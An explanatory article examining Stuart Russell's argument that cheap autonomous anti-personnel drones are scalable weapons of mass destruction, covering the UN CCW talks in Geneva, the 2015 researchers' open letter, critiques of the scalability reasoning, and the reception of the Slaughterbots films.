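# The argument that small autonomous drones are scalable weapons of mass destruction

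## The weapons, the treaty forum and the people involved

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2015 that small, cheap drones of this kind would be weapons of mass destruction (WMDs) because they are scalable, meaning that their owner can kill more people by sending more drones, without a matching increase in human operators. The definition of a WMD is contested, though it always includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Russell wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, and governments have discussed these weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. In November 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they extended the discussions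 for two more years without committing to binding rules.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

In this debate, a weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own targets, which requires neither consciousness nor malice. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Russell compares such a weapon to a chess program. People write the program and someone starts it, but nobody tells it which moves to make. It soon reaches positions that no one has seen before, and it calculates from the board where to move and which pieces to take. An autonomous weapon likewise chooses targets based on what its camera picks up, information the operator does not have when the weapon sets off.

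The chess comparison doesn't specify how much choice a weapon must have to count as autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters without an operator selecting each one. Its range of targets is very narrow, yet it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* pointed out in July 2026. A weapon doesn't need modern AI to fall into this category, but modern AI matters because it lets machines recognise a wider range of things, including people.

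A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a human operator, however far away, chooses its targets, usually over a video link. Software has blurred this distinction. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters that could correct their flight path after losing the radio signal and detonate on their own, though operators still selected the targets on their screens. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists as a myth the common belief that US policy requires a human "in the loop" for every strike.

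Loitering munitions, drones that stay in the air over an area and then dive onto a target and explode, cause the most confusion. The term describes how they fly, not who picks the target, so it covers both autonomous and human-controlled weapons. Human operators largely piloted early versions of the American Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. Accounts of the Turkish Kargu-2 conflict. Its manufacturer says a human operator carries out its strikes, while some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya that it had attacked retreating fighters there with no data link to an operator.

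Some machines could go in either category. The Altius drone, made by the American defence company Anduril, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. An observer could not tell how the drone's owner uses it just by watching it fly, or even by taking it apart.

Missile defence systems also fire without a person choosing each target, but nearly everyone in the debate treats them as a separate case. Russell does so because they aim at missiles and not at humans. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that such systems stand close to their users, who can see what is happening around them and switch the systems off, and that they react to a fixed and simple kind of target, a projectile in the sky. The US Department of Defense drew a similar line in its 2012 directive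 on autonomy, which allowed supervised autonomous systems to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks but not to select humans as targets.

Russell's mass-destruction argument is about anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people. Autonomous submarines and tanks can also kill many people, but they are expensive and too large to pack by the million into a shipping container. The word "swarm", used throughout the debate, means many drones that share information and act together towards one objective. Russell's argument depends only on the number of drones, not on this coordination, since a thousand drones that operated independently would be just as scalable.

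### The treaty forum in Geneva

The governments' discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. It restricts conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has a general framework and five protocols, so that states can add rules for a new kind of weapon without reopening the rest. The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. One of the main duties in that law is distinction, which forbids armies to attack civilians or to use weapons that by nature cannot tell civilians from combatants.

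The subject of autonomous weapons came to the CCW from the human-rights side of the United Nations. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on lethal robots. Arms-control officials do not usually read such reports. Angela Kane, then the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, recalled in 2018 that she kept raising it with governments because she wanted to move the subject from the General Assembly's human-rights committee to its disarmament committee. Sixteen countries there spoke in favor of using the CCW. One of the treaty's protocols had set an attractive precedent by outlawing blinding laser weapons before anyone had fully developed them. "It was a perfect fit, everyone thought", Kane wrote in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a reply to Russell's essay.

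The members of the CCW started with informal meetings of experts, held once a year from 2014 to 2016. France chaired the first and Germany the other two. Few of the delegates knew anything about the subject, according to Kane, so specialists came to brief them. One, from the AI company DeepMind, was given thirty minutes and concluded that the trip had not been worth making. At the end of 2016 the treaty's review conference, which meets every five years, replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", according to the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The group first met in 2017, for five days. Any member state may take part, so it is not the small panel of specialists that its name suggests.

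The change of format also allowed a single government to block a report. The chair of the GGE drafts a report on each session, and the states then adopt it by consensus, which means that it passes only if no state objects (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In Kane's view this gives every participant a veto and blocks the will of the majority. The rule covers procedural questions as well as major ones, such as whether to begin work on a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that, unlike a declaration or a code of conduct, obliges the states that join it). In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other states restricted the role of observers. The delegates had to hold the whole meeting in informal mode, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The UN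 General Assembly, by contrast, can adopt a treaty over the objections of a minority. It did so in 1996 with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, after that text had stalled in another body bound by consensus.

Consensus also affects wording, including the definition of an autonomous weapon, which the GGE did not adopt until 4 September 2026. The definition covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that "is capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, and of killing someone in doing so, without a human operator stepping in. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the session, the chair told delegates that "is capable of" applied to everything after it, and that the purpose a system was designed for did not matter. On that reading, the Altius would seem to fall within the definition even while its operators approve every attack. It would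 fall outside under Just Security's analysis, which treats the choice to let a machine act alone as part of what makes it autonomous.

Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, identified another unresolved problem with the text in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were functionally integrated with the weapon, but the final wording might also cover a distant sensor simply because its data could one day help select a target. The states also disagreed about the text's purpose. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the document created no new obligations, and told the meeting that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding treaty.

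### How Russell came into the debate

Russell had two qualifications for this forum that few of his colleagues shared. He co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, and he had spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which means detecting whether a state is cheating. He also sat on a regional committee of Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses by governments and armed groups.

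In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Russell asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. The email puzzled him. The organisation warned that a robot might shoot children playing with toy guns, and argued that machines would lack the compassion that sometimes holds soldiers back. Russell replied by suggesting a professional code for computer scientists, with a rule like "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." He thought any normal person would agree with that rule.

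Russell later came to see the worry about accidental targeting as a strategic mistake. It implied that better recognition systems would solve the problem, and the American and British delegations in Geneva were already arguing that automation could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. Russell feared weapons that hit exactly the people their owners want dead. When the CCW invited him to speak as an AI expert in 2015, he explained autonomy with the chess program, went through the technology, and ended by arguing that autonomous weapons would become cheap and scalable enough to count as WMD.

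Russell and others in the AI community decided afterwards that slides would not be enough to win the argument, and they turned to an open letter. The letter was his idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). He and fellow AI researcher Toby Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 at the field's main international conference, in Buenos Aires. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that they hoped to "help move the UN talks along".

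*Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), published on the website of the Future of Life Institute, gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible within years. They wrote that because autonomous weapons require no rare raw materials, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce and certain to reach the black market. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but did not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control".

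The letter does not use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction". Its comparison with the Kalashnikov also differs from Russell's argument. That rifle has killed so many people because so many people carry one, whereas Russell is concerned with what a handful of people could do with a single order. Someone could sign the letter and still reject the WMD label, so the signatures are evidence of support for a ban, but not for Russell's reason for it.

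Published counts of those signatures differ because people went on signing for years. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 others the day after the launch. A later copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. By 2022 Russell put the numbers at 4,667 and nearly 27,000, so roughly one signatory in seven was a researcher in the field. The letter's own page now shows 34,378 signatures. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. An article in Scientific American, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, treated the letter as significant because its signatories were the people who knew most about AI and robotics. Their expertise gives the letter real weight on whether a machine can find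 and recognise a person, but much less on how armies would defend themselves or how many people would die.

### The organisations around Russell

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, as an international alliance of campaign groups. The campaign works for a treaty. It did not organise the researchers' open letter, but its July 2015 statement welcomed the letter as an addition to a growing movement. The two efforts did overlap, and the head of Human Rights Watch's arms division signed the letter.

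The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded with several others, was the organisation closest to Russell. Tegmark wrote that FLI had "helped organize" the letter, and its staff hosted the text, checked the signatures and kept the list. FLI then paid for *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which Russell and a team of filmmakers dramatised his argument. It still campaigns for a treaty. After the Geneva conference of November 2026, Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

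Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell directs, studies how to build AI systems that reliably serve human interests. It had little visible part in this work. It opened in 2016, after Russell's first Geneva talk and after the letter, which he signed as director of a different Berkeley group, the Center for Intelligent Systems. When the film came out, CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017) credited it to Russell "in conjunction with" FLI, not to the center. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) lists two articles under his name, one written with Tegmark and two others. Russell's own history of his campaigning mentions FLI's money and the filmmakers' help but not CHAI. This evidence suggests that the center announced the work, Russell did it in his own name, and FLI paid for the film.

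## Stuart Russell's case: autonomy removes the limit on numbers

Russell argues that an army flying its drones by hand can attack with only as many at once as it has pilots. If the drones choose their own targets, they need no pilots, and the army can send as many as it can buy. Russell also expects such weapons to become small and cheap. If he is right, a militia or a few rich individuals could one day kill as many people as a nuclear weapon does, without a nuclear programme or an army.

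### The Geneva talk of April 2015

Russell first presented this argument to governments at the CCW's second informal expert meeting, held from 13 to 17 April 2015 (Wareham 2015, *Report on Activities*). He spoke on the Monday, in a session on technical issues. Many people in arms control then thought autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but Russell recalled in his 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* that his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in certain scenarios.

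Russell based his argument on what civilian machines could already do. According to The New Atlantis (2015), whose correspondent attended as a campaigner for a ban, he told delegates that computers had matched people at recognising faces and a thousand kinds of object, and had overtaken them at controlling aircraft. He showed a clip of small quadcopters building something together under software control. He said the humanoid robot of the *Terminator* films would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" next to what engineers could soon make. He complained that the whole discussion dealt with the next few years, and said delegates should ask where an arms race in these weapons would end. He thought physics would limit the weapons long before any shortcoming in AI did.

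Russell's own answer was a flying machine smaller than a tin of shoe polish, with just enough explosive to kill one person at close range. He recalls working out, while preparing for the meeting, that factories might eventually make such machines very cheaply and that a standard shipping container could hold a million of them. Since none of them needs supervision, "they could all be sent to do their work at once." He calls the scenario speculative. The New Atlantis doesn't mention a container in its account of the talk, so the only evidence that the container example dates from 2015 is Russell's recollection seven years later.

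### The argument step by step

In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) wrote that a weapon is scalable if its owner can increase its impact "just by having lots more of it". Kalashnikovs are not scalable, because a million of them require a million soldiers and more or less a whole country to support them. But just a few people can buy and program a million autonomous weapons.

In December 2017 Russell explained the idea to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by comparing it with Google (Crowder 2017). Google can serve a billion customers without employing a billion people because its software contains a loop, which repeats the same steps for each customer. To serve more customers, it buys more computers. "It's the same with death", Russell said, because once a machine can decide to kill, its owner can kill as many people as he wants.

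His argument comes to this:

1. Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon needs no operator of its own.
2. Engineers can make such weapons small and cheap.
3. A few people can therefore launch as many as they can buy.
4. The number of people they can kill therefore grows with the money they spend.

Suppose a group has a budget B and each drone costs c, so it can afford B/c drones. If people must fly them, and each of m operators can handle k drones at a time, the group can attack with B/c or k × m drones, whichever is smaller. Autonomy removes the k × m limit, so the group can use all B/c drones. If each drone kills at most one person, with average probability p, the expected number of deaths is then p × B/c.

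A human operator can handle only a limited number of drones. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism who agrees with Russell that swarms can be WMD, explained why in a Future of Life Institute podcast with Russell, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). Kallenborn said a security guard can watch 50 video feeds because they show empty hallways. In a battle, everything moves and the enemy is trying to hide, so one person can follow far fewer drones.

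This is also why small numbers of autonomous weapons don't worry Russell much more than piloted ones do. He told Crowder that anyone attacking with a few dozen drones "may as well have human pilots", since for now people would fly them better. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell (2022) guessed that home-made drones, piloted or autonomous, might raise the civilian casualties of a terrorist attack from tens to hundreds. He considered "the real threat" to be swarms large enough to cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions.

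### Why Russell thinks they could be worse than nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb kills whoever is near it, but Russell wrote in his essay that a swarm could select its victims and kill, for example, all the males aged between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religious or ethnic group. He told a House of Lords committee, in UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), that this would make the drones "very much more useful than nuclear weapons". He meant that governments would be more tempted to use them. Destroying an entire city has rarely served a government's purposes, but some governments have wanted to be rid of part of a city's population. The precision that the American and British delegations had praised for sparing civilians would also help an attacker target them.

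In the same evidence, Russell said that people can easily fool recognition software. A pattern printed on a tank can make an algorithm mistake it for an ostrich, and he expected armies to use similar tricks that designers would find very hard to anticipate. He also said that a weapon is much easier to build than a self-driving car, because the weapon typically has to work only nine times in ten, if that, while the car has to be almost perfect. That low standard might suit an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits, but killing one group and sparing its neighbours requires a much better machine. Russell therefore can't assume that the crudest and cheapest drones would also be selective.

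He also points out that drones would leave the city standing. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he imagined a swarm taking control of a metropolitan area the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and staying to threaten the rest. He said that a radioactive crater is of little use to anyone, but an intact city with its industry is "one of the ideal outcomes of warfare". However, holding a city this way would require drones that could stay for days or weeks, unlike the tiny single-use ones in the container.

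Finally, a drone war has no obvious point at which it becomes a catastrophe, whereas the first nuclear explosion in a war would be unmistakable. Russell wrote that casualties from drones could climb from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand "with no identifiable calamitous threshold being crossed", an observation he credits to others. This makes restraint harder, because governments restrain each other partly by agreeing on lines that nobody may cross, and an army that used fifty drones last week can use eighty this week without seeming to cross one.

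Russell's use of "scalable" changed slightly over time. In 2016 he gave nuclear bombs as an example of a scalable weapon, because their power had grown from tons of explosive to megatons. By 2022 he was calling scalability the bigger difference between drones and nuclear weapons. The word had come to mean that a few people could do as much harm as they chose, from a small amount to an enormous one. The newer meaning makes drones sound more usable, but it also makes the WMD label harder to apply, because ten drones, like ten hand grenades, are not a weapon of mass destruction.

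### Small drones and robot tanks

In 2019 Russell criticised ATLAS, a US Army project to use AI to help tank gunners. Asked about this for Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, he said, "I'm not too worried about vast autonomous swarms of battle tanks". He would prefer a world without them, but he regards them as weapons for wars between major powers. A new American tank cost around $9 million, and there are far cheaper ways to kill everyone in a city. A government also could not easily stockpile robot tanks in secret and smuggle them into an enemy's capital.

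He takes a similar view of submarines. He told the UK Parliament committee that there are "few civilians underwater" and that the arguments about autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft concern other issues, such as cybersecurity and accidental escalation. He had already told Crowder in 2017 that a treaty might ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and still allow autonomy in submarine warfare and air combat, where "the weapon-of-mass-destruction characteristic doesn't apply so much".

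That distinction is sensible, but it means that autonomy alone doesn't make a weapon one of mass destruction. An autonomous submarine needs no operator to choose its targets, just like an autonomous quadcopter, so if autonomy were enough, the submarine would qualify too. Russell must therefore also be relying on the quadcopter being cheap and able to reach large numbers of people.

### How much follows from autonomy alone

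Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, made the claim most strongly in early 2018, when they called scalability an "inescapable logical consequence" of autonomy. They were replying to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had spoken opposite Russell in Geneva in 2015 and had since criticised *Slaughterbots*. Scharre welcomed their reply in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security, but he still disagreed about how armies and governments would respond to such weapons.

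Part of the claim is true by definition, because a weapon that needed a person for every attack wouldn't be autonomous. So the k × m limit doesn't apply to autonomous weapons.

But the definition covers only what happens after activation, not the work people do beforehand. In 2016 Russell wrote that a million autonomous weapons would need "no human pilots, no support personnel, no medical corps". Autonomous weapons need no pilots by definition, but somebody still has to store, charge, move and release them. Russell said in 2021 that he had heard of large military drones needing up to 15 people each, for jobs that included launch, recovery and maintenance as well as targeting. Small drones would presumably need far fewer, especially if nobody had to recover them, but how many people a million of them would need is a practical question that the definition doesn't settle.

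Landmines already meet both of Russell's starting conditions, since they need no operator and are cheap. Kallenborn pointed out on the podcast that a mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because it responds to something in its surroundings and "decides" whom to blow up. Russell told the Lords committee that a mine costs about £6, and he imagined that small drones might eventually cost as little. Armies have laid mines in huge numbers, yet people don't usually call a stock of them a weapon of mass destruction. Unlike mines, which stay in place and kill only people who come to them, Russell's drones would go and look for people. The mass-destruction argument depends on their ability to do this in large numbers, which isn't part of the definition of autonomy.

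Large numbers don't always require autonomy, either. Russell often mentions aerial displays in which more than 3,000 small drones fly in formation under central control. He also noted in 2022 that militant groups could already send explosives to a preset location on aircraft that fly themselves there. An attacker who wanted to hit many buildings could therefore use many drones without letting any of them choose a target. But people move, so someone or something has to find them. This supports Russell's focus on anti-personnel weapons, the kind whose numbers depend most on autonomy.

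Even if Russell's reasoning about pilots is sound, his container scenario is a forecast that also depends on advances in chips and manufacturing. He told Breaking Defense that engineers could already build a working prototype and that mass production was the barrier. In 2021 he knew of no demonstration of a swarm of 10,000. The largest he could recall involved about 250 drones, which flew in formation and made fairly simple decisions. In 2022 he wrote that a fully autonomous quadcopter still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and power supply. The drones in the container would be a few centimetres across and would need special low-power chips.

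The attacker then has to bring the drones within range, and they have to reach people who may be indoors or behind defences. For deaths to grow in step with spending, p, the average chance that a drone kills someone, has to stay roughly constant as the number of drones rises. It could well fall, because the people easiest to reach die first, the others take shelter, and the defenders learn. Scharre's objections start with this possible fall in p. Russell's phrase "at once" partly answers them, because if a million drones arrive together, nobody has time to learn. The attacker would have less of this advantage in the next attack.

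Google's loop is a poor guide on this point. Google's customers seek out its service, and a computer that has answered one query can then answer another. A drone has to reach someone who is trying to avoid it, and it destroys itself in a successful attack, so it cannot be reused.

Russell has a good argument that individual failures need not matter. He wrote in his essay that a weapon that works 80% of the time is adequate by military standards, and that anyone worried about failure could send three instead of one. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so at least one succeeds more than 99% of the time. But extra drones help less against an obstacle that stops every drone of the same design. If three drones meet the same locked door, their failures are not independent, and sending thirty would not help much.

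The war in Ukraine has not yet settled these questions. Semafor wrote in July 2026 that Ukraine had reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. A month later, the United Nations and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2026). Even if the Ukrainian reports are right, they concern only whether a machine can find and kill soldiers. Nobody has yet reported an autonomous attack so large that Russell thinks human pilots could not carry it out.

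### The appeal to self-interest

Russell has moral objections to machines that kill people, but he didn't expect moral arguments to persuade the governments that mattered, "especially when they distrust the morality and honor of all the other governments", so in Geneva he appealed to their self-interest. A cheap weapon of mass destruction most helps those who could never have afforded an expensive one. He wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons would shift power from legitimate states to terrorists and criminal organisations, much as biological weapons would. On this view, the United States and Britain should be the keenest on a ban because they have the most military superiority to lose.

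Russell thinks the United States and Britain have accepted this reasoning before. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become cheap and widespread weapons of mass extermination. Henry Kissinger later argued to Richard Nixon that the weapons would spread and that America's enemies would use them on American civilians. In 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and Britain helped start the negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention.

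In 2016 Russell led a delegation of scientists to the White House to make his case. He later recalled being told there that such weapons were possible but that the United States would never develop or use them in the way he feared. He considers this naive even if it is sincere, because weapons made by the million don't stay with their first owners. On the podcast he said that 75 million Kalashnikovs were in private hands, and he later told the UK Parliament committee that about 100 million were in non-government hands. When committee members asked him about the "sole ownership fallacy", a phrase often attributed to him, he explained it as the assumption that only one's own forces and their allies will have the new weapon. The argument that autonomous weapons protect soldiers holds only while the other side has none.

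The biological weapons precedent illustrates the danger of proliferation well, but it is a weaker guide to what a government will give up. Russell acknowledges that biological weapons were hard to use, and Kallenborn added that armies abandoned them and chemical weapons partly because the wind might carry the agent back to their own troops. A drone that finds only the people its owner wants dead does not have these drawbacks, and the selectivity that makes Russell's drones so frightening would also make them much harder to renounce than anthrax. Nixon gave up weapons that his generals had limited use for, and he kept his nuclear weapons. Russell also points out that the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the convention.

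### What Russell has said since 2021

In late 2021 Russell gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures and devoted the second to AI in warfare. The BBC's summary, on Chartable's *AI in warfare*, mentioned the belief that AI could kill "on a scale not seen since Hiroshima and Nagasaki". Keith Scott of De Montfort University complained in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots* that Russell had ignored logistics and planning, where armies were more likely to use AI, and had left listeners thinking that lethal weapons were the only issue. The complaint is reasonable given the lecture's broad title, but it has little bearing on scalability, and Scott allowed that Russell was not wrong to discuss the risks.

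Russell's wording became more careful in one respect. In 2017 he said that autonomous weapons "automatically" become WMD because people can launch as many as they want. In 2022 he wrote that "entities able to put together large numbers of small autonomous weapons" can create WMD, which makes size and production part of the claim. He didn't become more cautious about the scale of the killing. In 2021 he agreed with Kallenborn that drones were unlikely to match the physical impact of the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. Two years later he told the Lords committee that drones launched in the tens of thousands, or conceivably the millions, would have "the same lethal effect as a hydrogen bomb". He also complained that, until 2022, the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress on autonomous weapons had left out the mass-destruction argument, which he called the main argument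 against them.

He was still campaigning in February 2025. In AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), he discussed Google's apparent retreat from its promise not to work on AI weapons. He said more than 100 countries had declared their opposition to autonomous weapons, and he saw a good chance that a majority in the UN General Assembly would support a resolution calling for a ban. He also warned that AI systems much more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, and this has since become the more prominent of his warnings. In February 2026, Bove's *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (2026) reported him as saying that the race between AI companies could put humanity's survival at risk.

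In November 2026, the month of the Geneva review conference, Russell gave a similar warning about open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year these models might pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people. Users could strip out the safeguards and use the models to make biological weapons, whose ban he had cited as a precedent for banning drones. Since nobody can contain software once it is released, he suggested building a permanent security lock into the chips that run it. He had made a similar argument about drones in 2023, when he told the Lords committee that trying to stop the spread of targeting software was probably futile and that a ban should apply to the physical weapons.

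## The film Slaughterbots: what it shows and how it was received

*Slaughterbots* is a short film, just under eight minutes long, that turns Russell's argument into a story set in the near future. FLI released it in November 2017, the week the GGE first met in Geneva.

### Why Russell wanted a film, and who made it

After two years of talks and interviews, Russell thought most people still misunderstood what worried him. He told Crowder about a meeting with a very senior official at the US Defense Department. The official assured him "with a straight face" that, according to his experts, autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the software that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell had never warned of that. He reasoned that if someone so senior had misunderstood, almost everyone else probably had too.

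News editors added to the confusion by illustrating the subject with pictures of Terminators. In his Issues in Science and Technology essay, Russell complains that these pictures make the weapons look like science fiction and suggest that the danger is a machine that becomes conscious and hates people. Scharre, who disagrees with Russell about much else, made a similar observation. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes him as being "continually struck" by the Terminator films' influence on the debate.

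Russell wrote a one-page outline and happened to meet people at Space Digital, a film and effects company, who could produce it. Little of his outline survived in their script, and the idea of a chief executive launching a product came entirely from them. Matt Wood wrote the film and Stewart Sugg directed it. Sugg's own page, *Slaughterbots*, credits FLI with commissioning the film, but Russell remembers roughly agreeing on the script with the company before FLI provided the money.

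They avoided the word "drone" in the title because American officials did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into the treaty talks. "Slaughterbots" was one of 10 or 15 names they considered, and Russell thinks the production team suggested it. Effects artists generated all the film's drones by computer, including the one that sits in the chief executive's hand.

### The sales pitch and the attacks

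In the first of the film's two storylines, the chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows off a palm-sized drone to a live audience. Labocine compares the scene to a Steve Jobs presentation. The drone recognises faces, dodges attempts to catch it, and detonates a small explosive charge against a mannequin's head. The audience claps and laughs. He then plays footage of the drones killing people and assures everyone that the victims are all bad. He complains that human soldiers "get emotional, disobey orders, aim high", a line quoted in The Next Web's *This fictional video about AI-powered weapons*. Finally, he says that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city, calls them unstoppable and declares nuclear weapons obsolete.

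In the second storyline, attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress and then university students in several countries. Common Dreams (2017) describes the students as human-rights advocates. Nobody can establish who sent the drones.

The attacks illustrate Russell's point that these weapons could target a particular group of people. They illustrate mass destruction much less, because the claim about half a city comes from a man trying to sell the product. When Crowder asked Russell whether he agreed that nothing could stop the drones, Russell answered, "of course, he would say that—wouldn't he?", but added that he knew of no effective defence. A viewer therefore can't easily tell which of the salesman's claims Russell would defend.

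Russell appears at the end and tells viewers that the film is "more than just speculation", since it shows the result of "integrating and miniaturizing" existing technologies. Digital Trends misquoted him as saying "militarizing". He says that AI could bring enormous benefits, even in defence, but that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom.

Saying that the technologies already exist makes the weapon sound closer to being ready than Russell thought it was. A few weeks later he told Crowder that within months his team could probably build a single quadcopter that would fly into a building, find a particular person and hand them a rose. Miniaturising, arming and mass-producing the film's drones would be harder, but he guessed that a wartime crash programme could do it in less than two years without research breakthroughs.

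### Geneva and the press

Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, reports that Russell presented the film on Monday 13 November at an event the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted alongside the Geneva talks. More than 70 countries took part in the talks that week. The Russian ambassador angrily dismissed Russell's presentation as science fiction. The chair of the talks, Amandeep Gill of India, assured people that robots were not taking over the world, much as the Pentagon official had. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI made the opposite mistake and thought the chief executive's presentation in the film was real.

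The film spread quickly, though the published view counts are hard to compare. On 5 December 2017 Crowder put its YouTube views in the hundreds of thousands, and by 22 December Scharre reported more than two million. Four years later FLI gave a total of over 70 million without breaking it down by platform. FLI may have combined views from several platforms, as it did for the sequel. The sequel had a little over two million YouTube views by 8 December 2021. Less than two weeks later, FLI's Jones (2021), in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter*, put its total across YouTube, Facebook and Twitter at more than ten million. None of these figures measures how many people watched to the end.

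Most of the press coverage was alarmed, and much of it repeated the film's message. A Guardian writer said the film made his hair stand on end, and The Next Web wrote in its headline that it made the Terminator "look like a Disney film". Among the reports collected in *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2017), one from Fox News repeated the salesman's claims that the drones could kill half a city and were "virtually unstoppable". CNN was more careful and said such atrocities "aren't possible today", although it expected that to change. Russell was pleased to see stills from the film gradually replace pictures of Terminators in news articles.

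Some commentators thought the campaign had become sensational. CNN's Matt McFarland pointed out that in 2015 the researchers had relied on petitions and dry phrases like "armed quadcopters", but were now warning of "slaughterbots". Critics had accused campaigners of scaremongering before. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, had replied that most of the comparisons with science fiction came from journalists and independent bloggers, and few from the campaign groups. That defence is weaker for *Slaughterbots*, since this time an advocacy group had paid for the science fiction. But the film does correct the error that Russell complained about, because its drones have no wishes of their own and kill the targets people give them.

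Academics also disagreed about whether frightening people was useful. In The Conversation's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins?*, one contributor warned that "over-dramatic films" could cause panic and asked for calm discussion instead. The other, Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, welcomed the film as a wake-up call. Scharre objected to the scenario itself, complaining in a piece published by his think tank, CNAS (2017), that the film's slick production helped to "gloss over its leaps of logic".

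The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, used the film's plot to argue against a ban. Its paper *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* argues that the drones appear to respect the principle of distinction, because they attack only the people their controllers have chosen, and that the real villains are those controllers. This is a reasonable reply to the fear that robots will shoot the wrong people, but it doesn't address Russell's worry about how many people a few controllers could kill. Choosing civilians as targets also violates the principle of distinction, however accurately the drones hit them.

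### The 2021 sequel

FLI released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's review conference that December. The same filmmakers produced it, now under the name Space Film & VFX. This one is a montage of mock news reports. DroneDJ's *Future of Life Institute continues call to ban AI-powered drone swarms* lists assassinations, bank robberies and attacks at polling places among the scenes. The first film began with an arms manufacturer selling to the military, but in the second almost any group can get the weapons.

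The first film ended with a general warning about letting machines choose to kill. The sequel recommends a specific remedy, a new treaty proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross that would, among other things, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This fits Russell's focus on anti-personnel weapons.

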